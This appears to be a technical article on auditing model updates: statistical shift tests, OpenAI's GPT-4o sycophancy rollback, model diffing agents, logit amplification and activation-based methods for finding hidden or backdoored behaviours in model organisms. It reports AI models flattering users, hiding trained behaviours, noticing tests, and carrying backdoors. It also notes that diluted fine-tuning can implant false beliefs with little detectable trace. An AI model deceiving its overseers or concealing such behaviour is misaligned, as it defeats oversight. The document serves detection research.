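The risk of a wrong verdict also adds up over successive updates. Balachandran limits this risk by dividing one error budget among all future updates, giving the kth update a share proportional to 1/k². With a total of 5%, the first update gets about 3% and the tenth about 0.03%. In a betting test, the tenth update would then need a wealth of about 3,300, compared with 33 for the first. Because wealth grows by multiplication, reaching the higher threshold takes only a little over twice as many inputs.

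### What the scores and inputs leave out

These guarantees apply only to the chosen scores on the chosen inputs, so a statistically valid test can still miss an important shift in behavior.

Random errors in the scores are a small problem if there are enough inputs. When Richter and colleagues added noise to the toxicity scores, the test needed more inputs but eventually reached the same detection rates. It is a bigger problem if the scorer gives the new behavior the same score as the old, or a better one.

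Choosing the wrong behavior has the same effect. The version of Qwen3.5-9B that Kaplan trained only on correct medical advice got no worse on self-interest, but with reasoning off, its refusal rate on harmful requests was 31 percentage points lower than the original model's. An evaluator who tested only self-interest would have approved the model. The refusal test had only 35 questions, though, and Kaplan treats the finding as exploratory.

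The choice of inputs matters just as much, and Richter and colleagues say that their test is not designed to find backdoors. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of whether a model falls below a performance standard on some group of inputs, not whether two versions differ. The evaluator can focus on suspicious groups as results come in, and the test sometimes reached an answer after as few as 20 observations. A model that passes may still fail on inputs the evaluator never tried.

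### The sycophancy update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. By April 27, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

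OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks before launch. Offline evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality generally looked good. The small number of users who received the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing.

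None of OpenAI's deployment evaluations measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Researchers at the company were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. The company weighed favorable measurements against a few testers' impressions and launched the model.

The A/B tests used realistic inputs from real users, but their scores were a poor measure of sycophancy. OpenAI believes the update became sycophantic partly because its training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. The A/B tests also relied on users' ratings and preferences, so they were likely to count some of the flattery as an improvement. Recruiting more users would have made the scores more precise without revealing the sycophancy.

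A dedicated test might have detected the shift with few answers. If the old version had endorsed a plainly bad plan in 5% of answers and the new one in 20%, 76 answers from each would usually have been enough. OpenAI has not published the real rates, so nobody outside the company can say how many answers the test would have needed.

The company's first statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, promised changes to training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy, along with more guardrails for honesty. In the longer account, OpenAI said that it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process. It also committed to:

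- treating hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is indirect or qualitative and the A/B tests look good;
- giving more weight to spot checks and hands-on testing;
- letting some users opt in to an early "alpha" test of certain updates;
- announcing even subtle updates and listing their known limitations.

OpenAI also acknowledged that its evaluations won't catch everything and that it sometimes learns about subtle changes in tone or style only after people start using the model.

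## Searching for unknown differences by questioning both models

A behavioral shift test works only for a behavior that someone thought to measure, and nobody at OpenAI had set up such a test for sycophancy. To find a difference that nobody has named, an evaluator can send both versions of the model a fixed set of inputs and look for patterns in the answers, or let an AI agent write new inputs as it learns more. An evaluator who can see both models' logits can also exaggerate the difference between them, and then needs far fewer answers to find rare behaviors.

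### Proposing differences from a fixed set of answers

In the fixed-input procedure, the evaluator collects both models' answers to the same prompts, uses software to propose differences, and then tests each proposed difference on answers to new prompts. The new prompts are needed because any two collections of a thousand answers differ in many ways by chance, and a thorough search will find some of them.

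Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared two ways of generating the proposals. They took 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and collected one answer to each from both models. One method relies on a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash:

1. Gemini reads the two answers to each prompt and lists the differences between them.
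2. The software replaces "Model A" and "Model B" in these descriptions with a neutral placeholder and groups similar descriptions together.
3. Gemini summarizes each group in a short phrase, such as "provides short and concise answers".
4. The software restores the names and attributes the behavior to the model that most descriptions in the group mention. If that model accounts for less than 65% of them, it discards the group.

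The placeholder puts "A is wordier" and "B is wordier" into the same group. If the two claims are about equally common, neither model is consistently wordier, and the 65% rule removes the group.

The other method uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations down into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts. A separate model, Llama 3.3 70B, reads every answer, and the autoencoder records which features are active. Gemini then describes the features that are active much more often for one model's answers, and these descriptions become the proposed differences. Llama reads only finished text, so this method also works with black-box access to the models being compared.

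Testing the proposals required answers to another 500 prompts, for a total of 1,500 queries per model. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) uses a smaller version of the procedure, in which a language model typically proposes a difference after reading 20 pairs of answers. It too keeps the prompts for proposing and testing strictly separate, because answers to the same prompt resemble each other and would make the test too easy.

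### Five measures of a proposal

To test a proposal, Kempf and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash act as a judge. The judge reads the proposal and a pair of answers in random order, without knowing which model the proposal refers to. It then decides which answer fits the description better, or that neither does. Two of the five measures come from these verdicts on the 500 new prompts, and one comes from verdicts on the original 1,000:

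- Frequency is the share of new pairs in which the judge sees the behavior at all.
- Accuracy is the share of those pairs in which the judge picks the model that the proposal named.
- Interestingness is a rating from 1 to 5, averaged over three language models, of how valuable the finding would be if it were true.
- Abstraction level is a similar rating that runs from patterns in single tokens (1) to broad habits of reasoning or interaction (5).
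- Acceptance rate is the share of proposals that the judge confirms on the data they came from.

Earlier work had combined frequency and accuracy into one score, which amounts to

frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1)

A behavior that appears in 10% of pairs, always in the predicted model, scores 0.1. So does one that appears in every pair but in the predicted model only 55% of the time. The evidence for the first is much stronger. On 500 pairs, the judge picked the predicted model 50 times out of 50 for the first behavior, which would almost never happen by chance. For the second, the judge picked it 275 times out of 500, and a fair coin gives a result at least that lopsided about 3% of the time. An evaluator who tests 40 worthless proposals should expect about one to look as good as the second.

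### What fixed inputs revealed

Two of the three comparisons involved model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known unusual property in order to test detection methods. One was a version of Qwen-2.5-7B fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Such a model also gives harmful advice on other subjects, which is called emergent misalignment.

Both methods found the harmful advice. As the language-model method described it, the behavior appeared in only 17 of the 500 new pairs (3.4%), but the judge attributed it to the fine-tune all 17 times. Random 50/50 guesses would all favor the fine-tune only about once in 131,000 attempts. So a behavior that is uncommon on ordinary prompts can still be clearly detectable if the reference model hardly ever shows it. Only the language-model method detected that the fine-tune's answers were also much shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead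 of 496.

The comparison closest to an evaluator's usual problem was between the stable version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and a preview from September 2025. Both methods detected that the preview used more tables, a change Google had not documented. In a direct count, tables appeared in 13.9% of the preview's answers and 0.7% of the stable version's. The language-model method described the tables as a way to organize information, while the sparse autoencoder method described more frequent pipe and hyphen characters.

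Across the three comparisons, the methods had similar accuracy, frequency and interestingness. The language model's proposals were more abstract, and the judge usually accepted more of them. An evaluator therefore loses little by using the language model, the simpler method, unless they care about patterns in individual tokens. Both methods were less accurate on the Gemini releases (63% for the language model and 72% for the autoencoder) than on the model organisms, where their averages were above 87%. Results on model organisms may therefore not predict how well the methods work on real updates. None of the five measures accounts for the differences that a method misses. Gemini 2.5 Flash also both helped to write the proposals and judged them, so it may have overlooked the same things at both stages.

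### Letting an agent choose the questions

In a 2026 research update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team described "diffing agents", which are language models that use a tool to send prompts to both target models. Unlike a fixed set of prompts, a diffing agent can follow up on a possible difference with more prompts. It sees the target models' answers but not their reasoning.

Each run begins with a seed prompt, such as a request for a haiku about a rainy Monday. The agent is instructed to assume that the models are identical and to look for evidence strong enough to reject this null hypothesis at the 5% level. It has up to ten turns and can request up to five answers to each prompt from each model. When it finds a pattern, it tries different prompts, looks for cases where the pattern fails, and states the difference and the condition under which it occurs. If no pattern holds up under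 these tests, it reports that it found no difference.

With one prompt per turn, the maximum budget is as follows:

| | Answers per model | Answers in total |
|---|---|---|
| One turn | 5 | 10 |
| One run of ten turns | 50 | 100 |
| All 50 runs, each with its own seed prompt | 2,500 | 5,000 |

The team does not specify how many prompts the agent sends per turn, and the total number of answers grows in proportion to that number. With three prompts per turn, the full set of 50 runs would require 15,000 answers. A single run requires far fewer answers than the 3,000 in Kempf and colleagues' procedure, but the full set does not.

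Five samples from each model can reveal only a very clear difference on one prompt. If all five answers from one model show a behavior and none of the other's do, dividing these ten answers between the models at random would produce a split that clean 0.8% of the time. It would produce a split of four to one or wider 21% of the time, so the agent has to confirm weaker patterns on several prompts.

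The 50 runs on each pair of commercial models produced nearly 50 findings, and the ones the team spot-checked held up. For example, when asked for fast code to compute Fibonacci numbers, Gemini 2.5 Pro consistently chose one algorithm and Gemini 3 Pro another. In short stories about a brave person in some profession, Gemini 3 Flash wrote only male heroes and often named them Elias Thorne. Few evaluators would have thought to write a test for either behavior.

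### Checks with known answers

Nobody knows the full list of differences between two commercial models, so the team also tested the agent on cases where the right answer was known. When both models were identical, the agent's false alarm rate was generally low, but false alarms still add up over many runs. Even if an agent applied its 5% significance level perfectly, 50 runs on identical models would produce 2.5 false findings on average. The team expects that using a separate agent to validate the findings would substantially reduce false alarms.

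For the next check, the team planted a behavior with a hidden system instruction, such as to reply in French, to avoid the letter "e" or to use British spelling. The software added the instruction only when another model confirmed that the prompt met a certain condition, so that the target stayed unmodified the rest of the time. The seven conditions differed in how often they held among the seed prompts:

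| Condition on the prompt | Seed prompts that meet it |
|---|---|
| Is in English | 50 of 50 |
| Is under 30 words long | 50 of 50 |
| Gives a direct command | 34 of 50 |
| Contains a number or digit | 22 of 50 |
| Puts specific text in quotation marks | 6 of 50 |
| Mentions an animal | 4 of 50 |
| Contains spelling errors | 0 of 50 |

A finding earned half a point for the right behavior and half a point for the right condition, with a quarter point for a version that was too narrow. The agent often solved the problem fully or in part, but it was much better at identifying the behavior than the condition. The team warns that this may depend on the behaviors and conditions it chose.

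More generally, the agent can see a behavior in a single pair of answers, because one is in French and the other is in English, but the condition appears in no answer, so the agent has to infer it by comparing prompts that trigger the behavior with prompts that don't. Each prompt also has many properties. All 50 seed prompts were short and in English, so the agent couldn't tell from them which of those two conditions mattered.

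To separate the effects of prompt length and language, the agent had to write a long English prompt or a short one in another language. In one run it varied the length and reported that the model switched from French to English at about 180 characters, which is close to the real limit of 30 words. In another run, the model used British spelling whenever the prompt was in English, and the agent reported the spelling but not that it depended on the prompt's language.

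In principle, three prompts could tell the seven conditions apart, since each well-chosen prompt can halve the list of candidates. But the agent had no list, and it had to notice the behavior before it could look for the cause. With the rarest conditions, it might not notice the behavior at all. Only four of the 50 runs began with a prompt about an animal and none with a prompt containing a spelling error, so in most runs the agent could find these conditions only if it happened to write such a prompt itself.

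### Is the second model worth the queries?

An evaluator could instead send every input to the candidate. The Google DeepMind team gave an almost identical agent access to only one model and asked it to find anything unusual. This agent often noticed the behaviors from the previous check because they were so odd, so the team compared the agents on subtler ones: answers about 10% longer than usual, the opposite indentation in Python code, and the opposite formatting of mathematics.

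The agent that saw both models almost always scored higher than the agent that saw only one. In one example, it noticed that one model indented Python code by two spaces and the other by four, although it missed that this happened only when the prompt mentioned an animal. The single-model agent reported that the model named all its fictional dogs and cats Barnaby, which may well be true, but the original model may do the same. It also couldn't tell that the two-space indentation was new, because that looks normal without the original model for comparison.

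Even strange behaviors are hard to find in a single model that hides them. For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 behaviors, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and not to disclose it. An agent that could only chat with the model had the right behavior among its ten guesses in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%, more than any tool that reads activations. With this tool, a second model writes varied text openings, and the agent gets all the target's continuations at once. Even with a good tool, some agents failed because they rarely used it, could not tell its useful results from noise, or did not turn good evidence into the right guess.

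### The model that assumed its user was a woman

Both black-box approaches failed to detect that the same model organism, a version of Gemma-2-9b, had been trained to respond as if the user is female. For example, when asked what to wear to a wedding, it answers as if to a woman. Kempf and colleagues compared it with the original model using both of their methods, and the Google DeepMind team used its agent. All three found other real differences, including shorter answers and less formatting.

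On the fixed inputs, the methods failed because of the prompts, not because the methods were too weak. Kempf and colleagues had a language model rate all 1,000 prompts, and only 57 seemed likely to reveal the assumption that the user is female. They then collected 200 answers to each of the 57 from both models. Fewer than 7% of either model's answers assumed a female user, and the two rates did not differ significantly. With one answer per prompt, the full set would therefore contain at most about four such answers from each model, too few for any analysis to recognize a difference. Another 513 prompts, selected from almost 20,000, gave the same result.

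The judges were also unreliable on this question. One judge labeled only one of two nearly identical answers as assuming a female user, though both contained the phrase "especially for women."

The choice of prompts doesn't excuse an agent's failure to find a difference, because the agent was free to ask about wedding clothes. Part of the problem may be that it is instructed to stop once it has validated one difference. If most runs end after finding that the answers are shorter, 50 runs may reveal little about less obvious differences. Telling each new run what earlier runs had found might help, although the team does not report trying this.

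The team blames the model organism, suspecting that training leaves many such models slightly "lobotomized", with several differences from the original that are more noticeable than the intended one. If so, the agent correctly reported the most obvious effects of the training, which a standard capability test might also have revealed.

Further training can repair the damage in at least some cases. In one organism from *How to train your model organism* (2026), it raised the score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, from 0.71 to 0.92. A method that reads the model's internal predictions then recovered the hidden rule with an accuracy of 0.76, up from 0.56. This suggests that damage can obscure a planted behavior, but this result involved a different behavior and did not come from a diffing agent.

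The two readings are compatible. Damage to the model explains why the agent found other differences first, but the agent might still have missed the gender assumption in an undamaged model. Testing this would require a model organism that behaves almost exactly like its original apart from the planted behavior. The Google DeepMind team proposes using diffing tools to build one.

### Exaggerating the difference between two models

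With all the methods so far, a behavior has to appear in the sampled answers before anyone can notice it. Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath found a way to make rare behaviors appear more often, which they describe in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025). The technique, now usually known as logit difference amplification, samples from a fictitious model that has changed in the same direction as the candidate, but further. For each possible next token, it computes

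z_amplified = z_candidate + α × (z_candidate − z_reference)

Here z is the token's logit and α sets the strength of the amplification. The system draws a token from the amplified logits, adds it to the text given to both models and repeats.

Suppose a model answers a harmful request with either "Sorry" or "Sure", and training has slightly reduced the lead of "Sorry":

| | Lead of "Sorry" in logits | Chance of "Sure" |
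|---|---|---|
| Reference | 12 | 1 in 163,000 |
| Candidate (α = 0) | 9 | 1 in 8,100 |
| Amplified, α = 1 | 6 | 1 in 404 |
| Amplified, α = 2 | 3 | 1 in 21 |

Each unit increase in α shifts the lead by another 3 and raises the probability about twentyfold. The evaluator needs every token's logits from both models, but commercial APIs return at most the top 20 or so. The technique is therefore mainly for developers and for evaluators of open models.

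Aranguri and McGrath measured its effect in three experiments. The last column applies the formula for seeing a behavior at least once:

| Behavior | Ordinary rate | Amplified rate | Answers for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers after training on data with 5% bad medical advice | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 | 89 instead of 29,956 |
| A backdoored model's hidden phrase, without its trigger | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 | 149 instead of 14,978 |
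| Compliance with a harmful request, 5% of the way through a training run | none in 50,000 | 1 in 25 | 74 |

Every amplified answer requires running both models, which halves the savings. The figures in the first and third rows each come from a single prompt, so they show how much amplification saves once the evaluator has chosen a suitable prompt. Only the backdoor experiment used random user prompts, and the two backdoored models that the Goodfire researchers tried occasionally produced the hidden phrase without the trigger even when nothing was amplified. If a backdoored model did this less often, there would be less to amplify.

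### False leads and later tests

The strength α has to suit the size of the logit differences. The three experiments used values of 0.3, 1 and 20, with the highest used for a model that had barely changed. If α is too high, the text becomes incoherent. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diff Mining* that some behaviors may not appear at any usable α, because their tokens start so low in the ranking that the text becomes incoherent before they surface.

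Amplification also exaggerates how common a behavior is. In the third experiment, it correctly predicted the kind of change but overestimated its rate by a factor of four. The amplified model complied in 1 of 25 answers, and the finished model complied in 1 of 100.

Amplification may even bring out a behavior that the candidate hardly shows. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes a comparison of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Claude Sonnet 4 and with an earlier snapshot of the new model. In scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, Sonnet 4.5 said more often than its predecessor that it was probably in a test, and amplification raised the rate further. This agreed with what Anthropic had already seen in ordinary samples. But the amplified model became blunt, and sometimes began its reply to a mistaken user with "Let me offer a reality check". Anthropic took this as a sign that pushing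 its measures against sycophancy too far could make a model rude, which is more a warning about future training than a fault found in Sonnet 4.5.

A later method, adversarial decoding, also amplifies logit differences. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) tested it on the 56 AuditBench models and found that it matched a white-box method that had substantially improved on earlier results for models trained on synthetic documents. Adversarial decoding can also work without the original model by using a version with a safety prompt as the reference.

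### Estimating the real rate

Checking whether the candidate really shows an amplified behavior can take as many ordinary answers as amplification saved. Two methods are meant to avoid this by estimating the real rate from the amplified one.

Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, mixed the logits of Qwen 3 4B with those of a copy that no longer refuses harmful requests. They measured how often various mixtures complied, and found that the logarithm of this rate fell roughly in a straight line as the share of the original model rose. Extending the line to the unmixed original gives an estimate of how often that model complies. They tested the method on requests that the original model had refused 100 times in a row, predicting which ones it would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. The method predicted this as well as ordinary sampling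 did, while using up to 30 times fewer answers.

A comment on the post explains how the line can mislead. Suppose the original model calls users a "buffoon" once in 100,000 answers and a "numbskull" once in a million, while the unsafe copy uses only "numbskull". As the unsafe copy's share of the mixture grows, "numbskull" becomes more common but "buffoon" does not. Extending the line back to the original model then gives an estimate of one insult in a million answers, less than a tenth of the real rate.

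Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, need only one amplified measurement. They studied fine-tunes that make a fault rarer, so they amplify in the opposite direction, from the fine-tune back through the original model and beyond. At a single strength α*, they label about 1,000 answers as faulty or not. The token probabilities of each faulty answer also show how quickly it becomes less likely as α falls. The average of these rates of change is the slope s of the line, and the estimated rate at any other strength β is

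P(β) = P(α*) × exp[(β − α*) × s]

In the main example, Qwen3-8B was supposed to compare secret tokens without leaking information through timing. At a strength of 4.5, 124 of 1,024 answers (12%) had the fault. With an invented slope of 1.6, the formula gives a rate of about 1 in 11,000 for the original model (β = 0) and 1 in 55,000 for the fine-tune (β = −1). One batch thus provides estimates for both models, whereas 2,000 ordinary answers from each would typically contain no faults.

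Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate that Reichherzer and colleagues measured directly. The method also needs unlabeled answers to choose α*, which brought the total to about 3,600 per case for short pieces of code. The tests covered only one model, fixed prompts and short programs.

On longer programs, amplification did not always produce the same faults as the fine-tune. In one task, none of the faulty programs that the fine-tune wrote appeared in the amplified sample, and importance sampling from the same batch gave a rate 77 times too low. The slope method's estimate was only 31% too high there, but it was five times too high for an earlier checkpoint on the same task and about eight times too low on a different task. An evaluator can't tell in advance whether an estimate will be accurate, because checking which faults the amplified sample lacks takes the large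 number of ordinary answers that the method is supposed to make unnecessary.

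## Reading a change from activations and logits on ordinary text

An evaluator who can run both checkpoints can give them the same ordinary text, such as random web pages, and compare the activations or logits they compute while reading it. The evaluator then doesn't have to wait for a difference to appear in an answer. Training on a narrow subject often leaves a trace in these numbers, even when the text is unrelated to that subject.

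Ordinary text takes little compute or human effort to use. A model reads all the tokens of a text in one pass, whereas answering a targeted question takes another pass for every token of the reply. Ordinary text also doesn't require anyone to think of a question or judge an answer. Reading 10,000 short texts can therefore take less compute and effort than asking 100 questions, so it makes sense to count texts and questions separately.

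### The Activation Difference Lens

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, introduced a method called the Activation Difference Lens (ADL). It works as follows:

1. Give both models the same 10,000 texts from a general collection. Record the activations in each model's middle layer at the first five tokens of every text.
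2. Subtract the original model's activation from the fine-tune's, and average the differences over all the texts. If h(n, j) is the activation for text *n* at position *j*, the average is

δ_j = (1/10,000) Σ_n [ h_fine-tune(n, j) − h_original(n, j) ]

3. Translate each of the five resulting vectors into a list of tokens.
4. Steer the fine-tune with each vector, which means adding a multiple of the vector to its activations at every token while it answers 20 everyday requests.
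5. Give the token lists and the steered answers to an AI agent, which proposes what the fine-tune was trained on. The agent may then question both models to check its idea.

The averaging in step 2 isolates the shift that training caused on every text. Most of the difference on a single text is specific to that text, and these specific parts largely cancel out in the average. If they are independent, the average of 10,000 of them is about 100 times smaller than a typical one, while a constant shift keeps its full size.

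Step 3 uses two existing techniques. The logit lens treats the vector as if it came from the model's last layer and computes logits from it. Patchscope gives the model a prompt with repeated words or numbers ("man → man", "1135 → 1135", "hello → hello") followed by a question mark. It replaces the activation at the question mark with a scaled copy of the vector, and the model tends to continue with words related to what the vector represents. The examples can distort the result, so Minder and colleagues use three prompts with different examples and keep only the tokens that rank high in all three.

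One test model had been fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Its Patchscope list included "stocks", "options" and "investments", although the texts were unrelated to finance. Asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered model wrote about tripling the risk and doubling the return. At the most informative position, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the training, depending on the test model.

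### What the agent could identify

Minder and colleagues tested the method on 33 model organisms, built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, and six had learned to give harmful advice. Six more played a guessing game in which they had to hide a secret word. The last had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences that another model had produced.

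The agent was GPT-5, and a second model graded its conclusions from 1 to 5. Each question went to both the original model and the fine-tune. For comparison, black-box agents received ordinary answers to the same 20 requests but no activation evidence.

| Evidence from activations | Questions asked | Broad training objective identified (grade 2 or higher) | Specific details identified (grade 4 or higher) |
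|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Yes | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| No | 50 | 39% | 1% |

Some of the black-box agent's successes come from the guessing-game models, because their responses include open statements that they are playing the game. If the agent identified all six of these models, they account for 18 percentage points of its 39% success rate.

However, an agent could earn a grade of 2 by identifying only the general subject of the training. One set of synthetic documents contained false baking tips, such as baking a cake at 450 degrees. An agent earned a 2 for recognizing that the training was about baking cakes, and needed the individual tips for a higher grade. The activation evidence therefore tends to reveal the subject of the training but not what the model now believes about it. An evaluator still has to question the model to learn its beliefs, but can start with questions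 about cakes.

The zero in the table counts only questions that the agent chose itself. The agent had also read steered and unsteered answers to the 20 requests, which took computation to produce. To find the highest steering strength at which the text stays coherent, the software generates ten answers at each of 20 steps, or 200 answers for every vector. This search is automatic and uses fixed prompts, so nobody has to guess the behavior in advance. Reading the texts takes much less computation. Five tokens from each of 10,000 texts come to 50,000 tokens per model, as many as in 100 answers of 500 tokens.

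The result held in a single run with a weaker agent, a version of GPT-5 that doesn't reason before answering. With activation evidence and five questions, the agent identified the broad objective for 97% of the organisms, compared with 12% for the black-box agent with 50 questions. Three grading models largely agreed on the grades (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.81, where 1 means perfect agreement).

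The reference can also be an earlier model than the one that was fine-tuned. In one test, Minder and colleagues compared ten fine-tuned chat models with the corresponding base models, so the difference also included everything the developer had done to turn the base model into a chat model. The trace of the false facts was weaker, but the agent's grades did not differ significantly.

### Why unrelated text carries the trace

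Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting, where a model adapts to peculiarities of its training data in ways that make it perform worse on other data. All the documents in a narrow training set share a subject, so a model can predict them slightly better if it represents that subject in its activations on every input. Training doesn't penalize this, because the training set contains no documents on other subjects.

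To test this explanation, they removed the shift and measured how well the model then predicted text. At every token, they replaced the part of the fine-tune's activation that lies along the average difference with the same part of the original model's activation:

h_swapped = h_fine-tune + [ (h_original − h_fine-tune) · u ] u

Here u is the average difference scaled to length 1, and the dot between the brackets and u is the dot product. Suppose activations had only two numbers and u pointed along the first. If the original model's activation is (1, 5) and the fine-tune's is (4, 6), the swapped activation is (1, 6). The first number comes from the original model and the second from the fine-tune.

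If the shift is overfitting, removing it should make the model worse at predicting its training documents and better at predicting other text. Both predictions held for the Qwen and Llama models, but only the first held for Gemma3 1B. Removing the shift made Gemma3 1B slightly worse on other text too, but so did the same swap along unrelated directions, probably because training had changed its activations so much that any replacement was disruptive. Swaps along unrelated directions had almost no effect on the other two models.

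### How the trace fades

If a uniform training set causes the trace, adding other material should weaken it. Minder and colleagues kept the 40,000 synthetic documents and mixed in up to 80,000 ordinary web texts. Even 4,000 web texts, one for every ten synthetic documents, made the trace much weaker. With equal numbers of both, no agent averaged a grade above 2.

Mixing in web text also weakened the models' belief in the false facts, much more in Llama 3.2 1B than in Qwen3 1.7B or Gemma3 1B. In Llama, one web text for every ten documents was enough to reduce the trace to the baseline level, while in the other two models the trace faded more gradually. A developer can therefore implant a false belief while leaving little trace that the lens can detect.

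The trace also became weaker when Minder and colleagues mixed unrelated chat data into training examples of harmful advice, though the agent with activation evidence still scored higher than a black-box agent with 50 questions. The models remained misaligned, and how misaligned they were depended far more on the subject of the bad advice than on the mixing. The absence of a clear trace is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

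Ordinary chat training covers so many subjects that it leaves almost no trace. Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of three models from the Qwen and Llama families and found no clear difference from the baseline. The one exception was a position in Qwen3 1.7B where the method produced seven Chinese phrases, such as "under the condition", which may have nothing to do with chat. The companies' training data is not public, so the comparison used an open chat dataset instead, which could have hidden a weak trace.

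Three fine-tunes of a small vision model fall between these extremes. They were trained on varied questions about medical images, pictures of food, or aerial and satellite images. The trace was almost absent, yet an agent that saw activation evidence but could ask no questions still did better than a black-box agent that could ask 50.

Asking five questions made this agent perform worse. It often had the right answer from the activation evidence and then got sidetracked. It could send only text, so it would describe an image in words, ask both models to describe it back, and get similar replies. The researchers found by hand that sending "Tell me about this image" without an image often revealed the answer. The original model usually refused because there was no image, while the fine-tuned model often described one that matched its training data.

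Minder and colleagues treat their success mainly as a warning about model organisms. Most of the 33 models were trained on narrow datasets, which makes them easier to diagnose than a commercial update that combines many kinds of data. The 91% is therefore weak evidence of how often the lens would explain an ordinary update. It is more relevant to an evaluator who suspects that someone has fine-tuned an open model on a single subject and made no effort to hide it.

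### Diff Mining: counting the tokens that training has boosted

The Activation Difference Lens averages over texts, so it works best when the training has shifted the activations strongly and in the same direction everywhere. Diff Mining, the method that Kocher and colleagues propose, looks for weaker signs in the logits. Both models read the same texts, and at every position the software computes how much the training has changed the logit of each token *v* in the vocabulary:

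Δ_v = z_v(fine-tune) − z_v(original)

It records the *K* tokens with the largest increases at that position. After processing all the texts, it ranks the tokens by how often each was recorded.

The following made-up example has a vocabulary of four tokens, three positions and K = 2. The increases on the list are in bold.

| Text so far | "cake" | "oven" | "station" | "river" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
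| "The train left the" | **+1.5** | +0.8 | **+1.1** | +0.1 |
| "She opened the" | **+1.2** | **+1.4** | +0.2 | −0.3 |
| "Rain fell on the" | **+0.9** | +0.3 | +0.4 | **+1.0** |
| Times on the list | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

"Cake" ranks first although none of the texts is about baking. It could still be far too unlikely to appear in an answer. If its probability after "The train left the" was one in a million, an increase of 1.5 in the logit raises it to about 4.5 in a million. An evaluator would have to sample the next token about 670,000 times for a 95% chance of seeing "cake" at least once. Diff Mining's count depends only on the increase in the logit, so the method can find tokens that are too unlikely for amplification to reveal.

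The recommended settings are 1,000 texts, the first 30 tokens of each, and K = 100. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a token whose logit changed at random would appear on the list at about 0.07% of positions. For the model that had learned to express a love of cats, " cats" was on the list at 11.7% of positions, followed closely by " cat" and " kitten".

Kocher and colleagues also tested how few texts the method needs. They varied one setting at a time on Qwen3 1.7B, trained on the false baking tips with one web text for every two documents. Results were consistently good with a few hundred texts, with ten or more tokens per text, and with any K of at least 100. At 30 tokens each, 300 texts total 9,000 tokens, which is less than the length of 20 answers of 500 tokens. The test covered only one fine-tune, and a weaker or less frequent change might require more texts.

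### Diluted training and planted beliefs

The main comparison with the Activation Difference Lens used versions of the same baking model, trained with zero to two web texts per synthetic document. At every ratio, Diff Mining found more relevant tokens and its agent received better grades. But the comparison used only the lens's logit-lens variant, so it doesn't show that Diff Mining beats the full method with Patchscope and steering. It also covered only one model family and one subject.

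A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 planted beliefs about reward models, which score answers during training. One belief was that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. Further training taught the model to hide these beliefs. In earlier auditing competitions on the same 52 beliefs, some teams did not uncover them even after tens of hours of work.

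A single pass of Diff Mining over web text produced tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. The list included " chocolate" and " Kotlin" (a programming language), which relate to two different beliefs. " atomic" and chemical elements such as " aluminum" also ranked high, matching the belief that reward models score responses higher when they give an element's atomic number in brackets. The most common token was "AI", which was on the list at 60.6% of positions and pointed to the theme the beliefs shared.

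Kocher and colleagues already had a list of beliefs to match the tokens against, which made their task easier than an auditor's. An auditor who reads " chocolate" doesn't know whether the model favors it, avoids it or believes something odd about it. Some matches are also loose, such as " math" for a belief about reassuring users that mathematics can be difficult. An auditor can use the tokens to choose subjects to ask about, but would still need to question the model.

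The choice of text also affected which beliefs could be detected. On a multilingual collection, the top token was " color", which matches the belief that reward models prefer Spanish answers containing a color word. On school math problems, " odds" ranked fourth, which matches a belief about writing probabilities as odds. Neither word ranked near the top on ordinary web text. This limit is more severe for a backdoor, whose effects may not appear on any text without the trigger.

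When a model has learned several things at once, one list can jumble them together. Kocher and colleagues therefore also tried non-negative matrix factorization, a technique for finding topics in collections of documents. They arrange the largest logit increases in a matrix M, with one row for each position and one column for each token, and approximate it as a product:

M ≈ W × H

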